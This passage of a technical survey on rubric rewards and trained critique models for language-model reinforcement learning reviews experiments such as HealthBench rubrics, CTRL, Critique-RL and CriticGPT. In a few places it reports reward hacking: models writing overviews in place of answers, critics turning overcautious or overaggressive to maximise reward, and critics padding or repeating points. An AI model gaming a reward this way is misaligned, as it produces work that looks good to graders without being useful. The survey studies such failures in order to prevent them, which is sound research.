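In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt. Their best rubric method improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms over training on a judge's plain rating from 1 to 10. It also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7%. The GPQA-Diamond result is the more independent check, because HealthBench grades answers against rubrics and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing.

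A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
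| A rubric written by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, giving it a rubric written without a reference answer added 8.1, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer added 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a correct answer contains, and a rubric is an effective way to do that. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the clinicians' own, but only when the model writing them could see a reference answer.

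Which model wrote the rubric mattered less. Without reference answers, rubrics from six different models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, led to 31.9%.

Rubrics helped most with weak judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, training on plain ratings gave a score of 22.0%, and training with rubrics gave 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were almost equal, at 24.9% and 25.0%. The gain didn't shrink steadily as the judges got larger, but rubrics raised the score at least slightly with every judge.

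### How the verifier checks an answer

The most thorough method is to send the verifier a separate request for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum of these verdicts explicit aggregation. At 7.5 criteria per question, the average in their data, scoring the 25,600 answers in Agnihotri and Kapoor's training run would take 192,000 requests. Zhang and colleagues make fewer requests by sending all the criteria at once and asking for a yes or no on each.

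Some judges give partial credit. The one in *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for training research agents, scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, keeping the middle grade that StepFun dropped. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* has to justify its verdicts with a one-sentence reason and, when an agent has broken a criterion, a word-for-word quote of the offending action. A developer can then check automatically that the quoted action exists. The judge must also avoid guessing whether the agent succeeded overall, since that guess could influence every verdict.

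A judge can instead read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It produced their best results overall. The judge can treat a mistake as fatal in one answer and trivial in another, which fixed weights can't do. But nobody can see how the judge reached its rating, and a single coarse rating produces ties that separate verdicts help to break. The researchers leave the choice to developers, since the weighted sum is easier to interpret and control.

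They also tested a fixed rubric of four general criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness), which did worse than rubrics written for each question. On the bicarbonate question, a verifier using the general rubric would have to know the safe dose, whereas the specific rubric includes it.

### How much the weights matter

Gunjal and colleagues tested their rubrics with parts removed and found that the importance labels made little difference. The full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 38.8% without the labels, 37.2% without the pitfalls, and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Another experiment with apparently the same setup as the full rubrics scored 35.9%, so a gap of one or two points may be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls had no effect because models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

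The weights may also matter less than they appear to because, under GRPO, a criterion affects training only if some answers in a group meet it and others don't. Its influence depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its verdicts. If 98% of answers meet a criterion with a weight of 5, the product is 5 × 0.14 = 0.7. If half the answers meet a criterion with a weight of 2, the product is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the lower-weighted criterion has more influence. This reasoning fits the rule of thumb Zhang and colleagues give their rubric writer, that the model should fail about half the criteria.

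Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. In the usual form of that method, the chance that an answer of quality θ meets criterion *i* is

$$P_i(\theta) = \sigma\big(a_i(\theta - b_i)\big)$$

where *b* is the criterion's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A separate network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion. The reward then reflects what the pattern of verdicts implies about θ. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, meeting only the first criterion earns the same sum as meeting only the other two, but the two patterns can be very different evidence of quality. The method can also choose the most informative criteria and skip the rest, which saves requests to the judge. It assumes that better answers are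 more likely to meet every criterion, which may fail when criteria conflict, as completeness and brevity often do.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also tries to keep information that is lost when criterion scores are added up. It groups criteria by the ability they test and trains the policy more on its weaker abilities. On scientific questions, it reports gains of up to 7.60 points over reinforcement learning that doesn't use this grouping.

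### Criteria that override the rest

In a weighted sum, several minor successes can offset a serious failure. Suppose a verifier gives draft A, which recommends the dangerous 780 mEq, credit for the formula (5), the calculation steps (3) and the patient's data (3). The bicarbonate rubric has a total weight of 23, so draft A scores 11/23, or 0.48. If draft B recommends the safe dose and misses only one optional criterion, it scores 21/23, or 0.91. The ranking is right, but 0.48 is a high score for an answer that could harm the patient. Gunjal and colleagues tell their rubric writer that an answer missing an essential criterion is invalid, but under a weighted sum such an answer can still earn partial credit.

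A developer can enforce this by setting the score to zero whenever an answer fails an essential criterion. Draft A would then get 0. However, this rule makes the verifier's mistakes do much more damage. If the verifier wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, and the rubric has three essential criteria, about 14% of perfect answers would score zero. Under the sum, an answer would lose only that criterion's share of the total for each mistake. On hard prompts, every answer in a group could also score zero, which would leave GRPO nothing to learn from. An override is therefore best reserved for a few criteria that the verifier checks reliably and that the policy can already meet some of the time.

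### Checklists compared with reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether checklists could replace the reward models that developers commonly use to build preference pairs. They wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote two answers to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that code can check exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, they averaged the judge's score with a program's result. They then took a weighted average over the items, kept the 40% of pairs whose answers differed most on at least one item, and trained the smaller model on these pairs with DPO.

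The comparison methods differed in how they chose the better answer. Two used scalar reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. A third used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and the same 25 scores but no checklist, and a fourth had the judge rate each answer on four fixed qualities. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its answers to general requests beat another model's.

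| Source of the preference pairs | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench (constraints met) | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge with four fixed qualities | 69.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
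| Judge with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists did not lower the model's score on any benchmark, although they raised it by just 0.1 points on the strict version of IFEval. Without a checklist, the same judge made the model worse on all five benchmarks. In one example that suggests why, a user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of fragments in several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

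The title overstates the results for general requests. Training with Skywork led to a much higher score on AlpacaEval than training with checklists, and a slightly higher one on Arena-Hard. The study supports the narrower conclusion that checklists teach a model to follow detailed instructions more reliably than these reward models do. When the researchers started from a version of the model without instruction training, checklists did not beat ordinary imitation of good answers on FollowBench.

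Skywork and ArmoRM were nevertheless much better at choosing the preferred answer on RewardBench. On the benchmark's reasoning questions, Skywork was right 98.1% of the time and ArmoRM 97.3%, compared with 88.5% for the checklists. Again, a critic's benchmark accuracy did not predict its value for training.

Models trained with early versions of the checklists sometimes exploited a gap in them by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist requiring a direct response without unnecessary material. Scoring is also slow. It took 92 hours on eight H100 processors with 25 scores per item, and 40 hours with five. Five scores worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench but gave less consistent gains on FollowBench.

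### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric of basic requirements stops being useful once most answers meet them. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage in training. They start from the policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where *r* is the critic's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. High-scoring answers therefore come to make up most of what the policy writes.

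Their formula can be used to calculate how much a critic's scoring errors hurt the trained policy. Here an answer's quality is its rank among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and β is 0.2. If the critic scores every answer at its true quality, the trained policy's answers beat the starting model's 81% of the time. That falls only to 79% if the critic reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, but to 63% if it reverses the order of the best half instead. The policy moves equally far from the starting model in all three cases, so they could not be told apart by the KL penalty.

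The starting model rarely produces excellent answers, so the researchers took them from stronger models. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone, then revised it to distinguish between two strong answers. In the version with several rounds, each round used the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric.

One prompt described a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right diagnosis, a blood clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and another for mentioning other nerves the clot can affect. Only the first answer met them, and the scores became 25/27 and 22/27, or 0.93 and 0.81.

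The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of rubric. In the table, "strong" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, "weaker" ones from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and "varied" ones from 16 leading models. The first two columns of figures show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better, counting ties as wrong. The last two show results after training on medical questions. The win rate is against Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

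| Rubric | Accuracy, better answers | Accuracy, worse answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one weaker pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one strong pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four strong, varied pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 0.351 |

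The pattern was similar in finance, where the win rate rose from 37.2% with the first rubric to 49.6% with the last. Strong pairs were more useful than weaker ones, and adding more pairs helped further. Zhang and colleagues do not report a test with four weaker pairs, so the table can't show how much of the later gain came from better answers and how much from extra rounds of revision.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the winners so that disagreements between two models would not affect the comparison. The win rates could therefore partly reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, but scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by clinicians, improved similarly.

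An ordinary scalar reward model, trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own answers, led to a win rate of 26.8% and a HealthBench score of 0.304, both higher than the results from the rubric written from the prompt alone. Even the best rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on fewer than half the pairs of better answers. Zhang and colleagues combined verdicts with the simplest weighted average and note that a better method might improve the results.

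### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric distinguishes less between answers as the policy improves, because criteria that every answer meets no longer create differences in score. Developers can rewrite the rubric during training to restore those differences, and some rewrite it to penalise tricks that the policy has learned. *DR Tulu* rewrites its rubric in training a model to write research reports.

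*AMARIS* (2026) limits changes to the rubric by dividing it into a fixed set of anchor criteria, such as correctness, and a smaller adaptive set. A language model reviews the training record and updates only the adaptive criteria. Its instructions cap the total reward and discourage drastic changes while the policy is learning well, which could destabilise training.

Rewriting a rubric between steps doesn't interfere with GRPO as long as all the answers in a group are scored on the same criteria. But it makes progress harder to measure, because a score of 0.7 under a harder rubric may mean a better answer than 0.8 under the original. Developers need a second rubric that stays fixed, or an outside test, to see whether the policy has improved. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can drift when the rubric and the policy keep adapting to each other.

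### Rubrics in large training runs

OpenAI used written rules as rewards before rubrics for individual prompts became common. According to Shan and Shao, its Rule Based Rewards method (2024) showed that developers could combine rules in ordinary language into a direct reward for safety training. The reward could then follow the rules as written, without a reward model first learning them from people's comparisons.

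DeepSeek's models have judged their own answers for several generations. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. Taking a majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench from 87.0% to 89.6%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds rubrics for tasks that a program can't check, and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy's judging along with its writing. DeepSeek reports that this needed only a small set of varied human annotations, and attributes the scores' robustness to the model's ability to reason about what it is judging. The description of the method doesn't compare it with a scalar reward model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

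In DeepSeek-V4, this training produces specialist models for different domains. The final model then learns to match the specialists' outputs, a process called distillation, so the rubric rewards shape it only indirectly.

Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, has its judges compare answers in pairs instead of adding up points. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that one copy of Kimi K2 wrote answers and another, the critic, compared them under three rubrics. The critic first learned to judge from a mix of public and in-house preference data. According to *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, the rubrics included a core set and a set written by human annotators. *Kimi K2 Post-Training*, a tutorial from the cloud provider centron, lists clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity among the core values. Another set of rules forbids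 opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. The tutorial adds that Moonshot kept refining the critic during training with results from tasks that a program could check.

Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe its judge as an agent that writes its own rubric before the tournament of paired comparisons. A comparison can separate two answers that would tie on a checklist, such as the two that scored 18 out of 20, but the developer gets only a ranking, which doesn't show whether the winning answer is good enough to use. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge compares each pair in both orders, while a rubric needs one reading of each answer.

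## Training critics that write their feedback

Usually, the generator writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises the draft using those comments. On the bicarbonate question, a comment on the 780 mEq dose could lead to a revision that recommends 150 mEq. The generator usually stays fixed while the critic is trained to write such comments. These critiques are used to guide revision, whereas Critic-RM's critiques only improve a score, and some other critics argue against the generator.

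Training such a critic by reinforcement learning requires a reward for each critique, but there is no single correct critique to compare against. Many different comments on the 780 mEq draft could lead to a safe dose. An early solution was to score the revision instead. In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. In one task, GPT-3 wrote plans for everyday jobs, and a useful critique might point out that a dishwasher's soap dispenser has to be opened before soap can go in. The critic's reward was the overlap in wording between GPT-3's revised plan and a reference plan. This raised similarity scores by up to 10% in relative terms over other ways of producing critiques.

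### Five rewards for a critique

Let *R*(*y*) be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, with $y_0$ for the draft and $y_1$ for the revision. Let *v* be the critic's own verdict on the draft, also 1 or 0. Researchers have used five main rewards:

- The revision reward is $R(y_1)$, so a critique earns 1 if the revision is right.
- The improvement reward is $R(y_1) - R(y_0)$.
- The repair bonus is 1.0 if a wrong draft becomes right, 0.2 if a right draft stays right, and 0 if the revision is wrong.
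- The verdict reward is 1 if $v = R(y_0)$ and 0 otherwise. It needs no revision.
- The preference reward is a score learned from comparisons of critiques by people or a judge, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Experts can also rate critiques directly, as they have for philosophical arguments.

The table compares the rewards that depend on the revision.

| Draft | Revision | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Repair bonus |
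|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The revision and improvement rewards have identical effects if the training algorithm compares several critiques of the same draft, because $R(y_0)$ is the same for all of them and subtracting the group's average removes it. The repair bonus then differs from them only on correct drafts, where it shrinks the reward gap between keeping the answer and breaking it from 1 to 0.2. Standard GRPO would remove that difference too, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

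### Rewarding code that works

Programming suits the revision reward because tests can check the revised code. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this reward in its method, CTRL. The critic was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a fixed copy of the same model wrote and revised the code. Each critique contained an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.

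In the first stage, the critic learned by imitation. The researchers ran the draft code and showed the model the results, including error messages, to help it write example critiques. They then trained the critic to produce those critiques without seeing the results. In the second stage, they trained the critic with GRPO, which compared several critiques of the same draft. A critique scored 1 if the revised code passed every test.

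The next table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems. The middle columns give shares of all problems.

| Critic | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.88% |
| Untrained model | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After imitation | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

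Only 7.88% of the first drafts were correct, and the generator turned about 38% of those into incorrect ones when it revised them using feedback from the critic trained by imitation. Training the critic with reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%. The final pass rate with this critic was the same as when the untrained model wrote critiques and could see the test results. When the generator received the raw test results without a critique, the pass rate was only 8.97%.

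Reinforcement learning with the revision reward taught the critic to give better advice but did not make it much better at recognising wrong code. Xie and colleagues measured the critic's verdicts with the F1 score, which falls when a critic misses cases or raises false alarms. The score, averaged over passing and failing code, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during imitation, but only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

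The critic also helped a stronger generator, GPT-4o. Five rounds of critique and revision with the critic raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while GPT-4o's critiques of its own code brought no gain. On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, GPT-4o's pass rate was lower with the trained critic (34.1%) than with the untrained one (35.5%). When the Qwen model wrote the code for LiveCodeBench, the trained critic's advice raised the share of programs that ran out of time from 10.5% to 16.6%, although more programs passed overall.

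Other developers rely on imitation alone. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a rubric for each answer and then, for each criterion, a score, a reason, a suggestion and an improved answer. They trained smaller models to produce the same sequence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% for the same model without the training. GPT-5 also judged the results, which may favour a model trained to imitate it.

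In *CriticGen*, the reason and the suggestion in a critique helped only in combination. A 4-billion-parameter version of the critic improved 73.5% of answers with the full sequence, 60.5% without the reason and 61.6% without the suggestion. When it learned only to rewrite the answer, it improved 62.4%.

### Critics that are too cautious or too aggressive

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, studied what critics learn from rewards based on the revision. They used Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They first trained the generator to revise its work according to critiques, then kept it fixed. They taught the critic the format using example critiques that had led to correct revisions, then trained it with the revision reward, the improvement reward or the repair bonus.

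All three rewards gave disappointing final accuracy. With the revision and improvement rewards, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the generator to keep its answers, so the generator changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but repaired hardly any more wrong drafts. With the repair bonus, the generator repaired more wrong drafts, but the critic's aggressive advice kept leading it to change right answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because all three rewards depend on the generator's answers and none directly rewards an accurate verdict.

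A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that when the critic urges a change, the generator repairs 10% of wrong drafts and breaks 30% of right ones, and that it keeps any draft the critic approves. If the critic thinks a draft is wrong with probability *q*, urging a change raises the expected revision reward by 0.1*q* and lowers it by 0.3(1 − *q*). An honest critic would object whenever *q* is above 50%, but objecting increases the expected reward only when *q* is above 75%. To maximize its reward, the critic should therefore approve many drafts that it thinks are probably wrong. With the repair bonus, breaking a right draft lowers the reward by only 0.2 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 37.5%. The critic should then object to many drafts that it thinks are probably right.

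### Adding a reward for the verdict

The remedy in *Critique-RL* is to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns only the verdict reward, with the usual KL penalty. In the second, it maximises the average of

$$R(y_1) + \beta_1\,\mathbb{1}[v = R(y_0)] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The middle term is the verdict reward, and the KL penalty now measures the distance from the critic produced by the first stage. The main text gives β₁ as 0.2, but the appendix gives 0.9, so the verdict's weight is unclear. In the appendix's tests, small changes to either coefficient made little difference.

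The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the accuracy of the final answers, followed in brackets by the accuracy of the critic's verdicts on the drafts. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K, and AQuA is multiple choice.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Imitation only | 51.8% (67.6%) | 78.8% (79.4%) | 59.5% (68.7%) |
| CTRL's revision reward | 53.9% (71.4%) | 81.4% (83.4%) | 65.0% (71.7%) |
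| Two-stage training | 58.4% (85.2%) | 87.7% (90.4%) | 65.8% (78.1%) |

Two-stage training raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on these three tests compared with using no critic, and by 5.7 points on two tests outside the training data. The extra computation does not explain the gain on MATH. When the generator itself was trained with reinforcement learning, a majority vote over twelve answers reached 56.8%, below the 58.4% from a single draft, critique and revision.

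Xi and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them, using the 3-billion-parameter model on MATH. The full method reached 48.6%, compared with 47.6% without the first stage and 45.9% without the second. Dropping both the verdict reward and the KL penalty from the second stage gave 47.3%. When the critic was also learning to give verdicts, the choice of revision-based reward made little difference, with the improvement reward giving 48.2% and the repair bonus 47.7%. The differences are small, and some of the full method's advantage over a single stage may come from longer training, since it trains for 500 steps in each stage.

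On harder questions, some critics are poor at judging whether a draft is correct. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model got 21.6% of its drafts right. Critics trained by imitation or with revision-based rewards judged only 21% to 24% of the drafts accurately. They were probably approving almost all of them, since approving every draft would have scored 21.6%. The two-stage critic reached 51.1%, still below the 78.4% it could have scored by rejecting every draft.

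Even so, accuracy on TheoremQA rose to between 29% and 30% with every critic. The generator may simply have benefited from a second attempt. The experiment didn't test revision without a critique, so the results can't show how much the critiques contributed.

Other papers have also adopted rewards for both verdicts and revisions. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) uses the same order of stages to train a critic of generated web pages, where running the page shows which requirements it meets. *ProCrit* (2026), which deals with sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, adds the two rewards together. Its critic gives the draft a score *s* between 0 and 1, and earns *s* − 1 if the draft is right and 1 − *s* if it is wrong. This is not a proper scoring rule, because it favours exaggeration. A critic that estimates a 70% chance that the draft is right has an expected reward of −0.12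 for reporting 0.7 and 0 for reporting 1.

Learning to give verdicts can also make a model better at the task it judges. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model partly on writing code and partly on judging whether code was correct. The model scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 56.6 after training only on writing code. Training only on judging gave worse results than training only on writing code.

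The generator can also be trained to use feedback and to ignore bad advice. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the model that revises the draft, giving it supportive, neutral or opposing feedback at random. It sets a separate reward for each of the four combinations of right and wrong drafts and revisions, because a reward based only on the final answer would score a corrected draft the same as one that was right from the start.

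### When revisions can only be compared

A judge can say whether a revision is better than the draft even when the task, such as writing a summary or giving advice, may have no right answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, RCO, on this comparison. The generator writes five revisions from each critique. A 72-billion-parameter judge compares each revision with the draft twice, once in each order, and records 1 for a better revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a worse one. The critique's utility is the average of these ten scores. For example, seven wins, one tie and two losses give a utility of 0.75.

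The critic learns from four critiques of each draft, written before training starts. For each critique *c*, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(c)}{p(c)} - \frac{u(c)}{\beta} + \log Z\right)^2$$

where $p_\theta$ is the critic in training, *p* is the starting critic, *u* is the utility and *Z* is the average of $e^{u/\beta}$ over the four critiques. The loss is zero when the critic has multiplied each critique's probability by $e^{u/\beta}/Z$. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and β is 0.5, the best critique should become 1.9 times as probable and the worst 0.38 times. The size of the differences therefore matters, whereas DPO would use only the order.

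Yu and colleagues trained five critics with RCO on conversation, summarisation, question answering, mathematics and code. They also trained the same critics with DPO on a judge's direct preferences between critiques. In the final test, GPT-4 compared one revision per critique with the draft. Averaged over the five critics, revisions scored 70.7% with the untrained versions, 73.3% after DPO and 81.0% after RCO. GPT-4's separate quality ratings, from 1 to 10, averaged 6.08, 6.11 and 6.44 in the same order.

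The comparison suggests that critiques a judge rates highly do not always help. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also used different losses. Generators that revised their own drafts without a separate critic scored 72.6%, slightly better than with an untrained critic.

*Critique-RL* also has a version for open-ended text, in which a reward model replaces the answer key. For news summaries, the critic wrote a grade along with its comments and received a higher reward when its grade was closer to the reward model's. Training reduced the average error in its grades from 2.77 to 0.98 points on a ten-point scale. The reward model's average score for the revised summaries rose from 19.9 with an untrained critic to 20.8 with the trained one. But the same reward model supplied the training rewards, so an independent judge might have found less improvement.

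### Whether the critique caused the improvement

The quality of a revision is an unreliable measure of the critique, because the generator may improve the text without using the comments or fail to carry out good advice. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) addresses the first problem by keeping a critique for training only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

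In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) first varied the sizes of the critic and the generator on creative writing and research reports. They found that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that has to act on it. A judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the same generator did not reliably follow them more closely or improve more. When the critique stayed the same, larger generators followed it more closely and improved more.

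The researchers then trained three critics, each starting from Qwen3-8B, with different rewards from a 120-billion-parameter judge:

- For critique quality, the judge rated the critique without seeing the revision.
- For improvement, it compared the revision with the draft.
- For the joint score, called TAIScore, it saw the prompt, draft, critique and revision together.

The judge first rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the critique, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether the text still fits the original request. It then gives the joint score, an overall rating from 1 to 10, and only this score serves as the reward. GRPO compares four critiques of the same draft, each with its own revision.

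The table gives results on WritingBench, where the average draft scored 72.33. The first column of figures shows how much one revision improved the draft. The second shows the score of new drafts after the generator trained with DPO on pairs in which the revision was better than the draft.

| Source of the critique | Gain from one revision | Score after training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 | |
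| A generic critique | +1.01 | |
| A joint-score critique of a different text | +0.55 | |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critic rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Critic rewarded for improvement | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| Critic rewarded with the joint score | +2.78 | 75.96 |

Almost a point of the improvement came from revising at all. Beyond that, the critiques added 0.93 points with the quality reward, 1.14 with the improvement reward and 1.81 with the joint score. The critic trained on the joint score helped more than an untrained model fifteen times its size. Its critiques had to match the text, since swapping them between texts made the revisions worse than those made without a critique.

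The advantage was smaller after the generator had trained on the revisions. The joint score led the improvement reward by 0.33 points and the quality reward by 0.78. It also came first among the three on every other measure in the study, with its largest lead on a test of creative long-form writing (53.8, against 49.8 for quality and 45.1 for improvement). The reported margins of error cover only repeated generation from one trained model, so they don't show how much the ranking would vary between training runs.

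The study also leaves open a simpler explanation for the joint score's success, which is that the improvement reward is noisy. The gain from a second attempt alone is roughly the same for every critique of a draft, so GRPO mostly subtracts it. But a weak critique can still happen to precede a good revision, and with one revision per critique, such luck can have a large effect. RCO reduces this noise by averaging over five revisions. Kim and colleagues did not test whether that would make the improvement reward work as well as the joint score.

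Since a critique's usefulness depends on the generator, a critic can become outdated as the generator improves. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds, using the same total number of prompts and preference pairs as a single round. This raised the WritingBench score from 75.96 to 76.72. Three students also compared outputs blind on 50 prompts. Their majority votes favoured the alternating method over a single round by 36 to 5, with eight ties, and a single round of joint-score training over the original generator by 42 to 3. The students did not compare the three rewards with one another.

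Matching the critic to the generator also helped. The critic trained to help the 8-billion-parameter generator raised its score by 3.63 points, while critics trained to help a 3-billion-parameter Llama model or a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it by 2.29 and 2.75 points. To check that the reward did not just depend on the choice of judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore the critiques for 200 prompts. It chose the same best critique as the original judge for 89.5% of the prompts.

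### Judging the critique itself

CriticGPT, a code critic from 2024, learned from people's preferences between critiques and did not use revisions. People disagreed more about critiques when they didn't know what was wrong with the code, so McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe them. The programmers then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description. Critics trained without the altered code did much worse.

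CriticGPT's training exposed a trade-off. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug, but also more likely to invent one or complain about trifles. The researchers controlled this by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a generator, because finding out would have required a separate, expensive training run for each setting. Programmers working with CriticGPT achieved a better balance than the critic alone. They removed many of its doubtful comments and still wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it.

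The same trade-off appears in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), which rewards critiques for resembling human ones. At first, the reward was the share of a human reviewer's points that the critic covered. The critic learned to make too many points, and its benchmark results fell even as its reward rose. The researchers switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes unnecessary points. Late in training, the critic began repeating the same points, which raised its score while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

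*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to build rubrics for judging a critic's reasoning. The critic compares two answers, explains its reasoning and chooses one. Rewarding the critic for its choice is weak feedback because a critic with bad reasoning will still choose correctly about half the time by chance, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. Human critiques could help correct this, but they are expensive. Of the 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 had a human critique and the rest had only a label for the better answer.

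From the human critiques, a model learns to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. If the numbers are *m*, *u* and *e*, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If three points match, one is missing and one is misstated, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The critic's reward is 1 + λ*q* if it chooses the right answer, 0 if it chooses the wrong one and −1 if its output has the wrong format. A plausible explanation therefore doesn't increase the reward for a wrong choice.

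Repeating a point doesn't raise *q*, because the formula counts each key point once. Inventing a fault that is not on the list doesn't lower *q* either, so the formula doesn't directly protect against false claims, which were a problem for CriticGPT. The critiques in the experiment were about as long as those from other methods, which suggests that the critic did not learn to add many extra claims.

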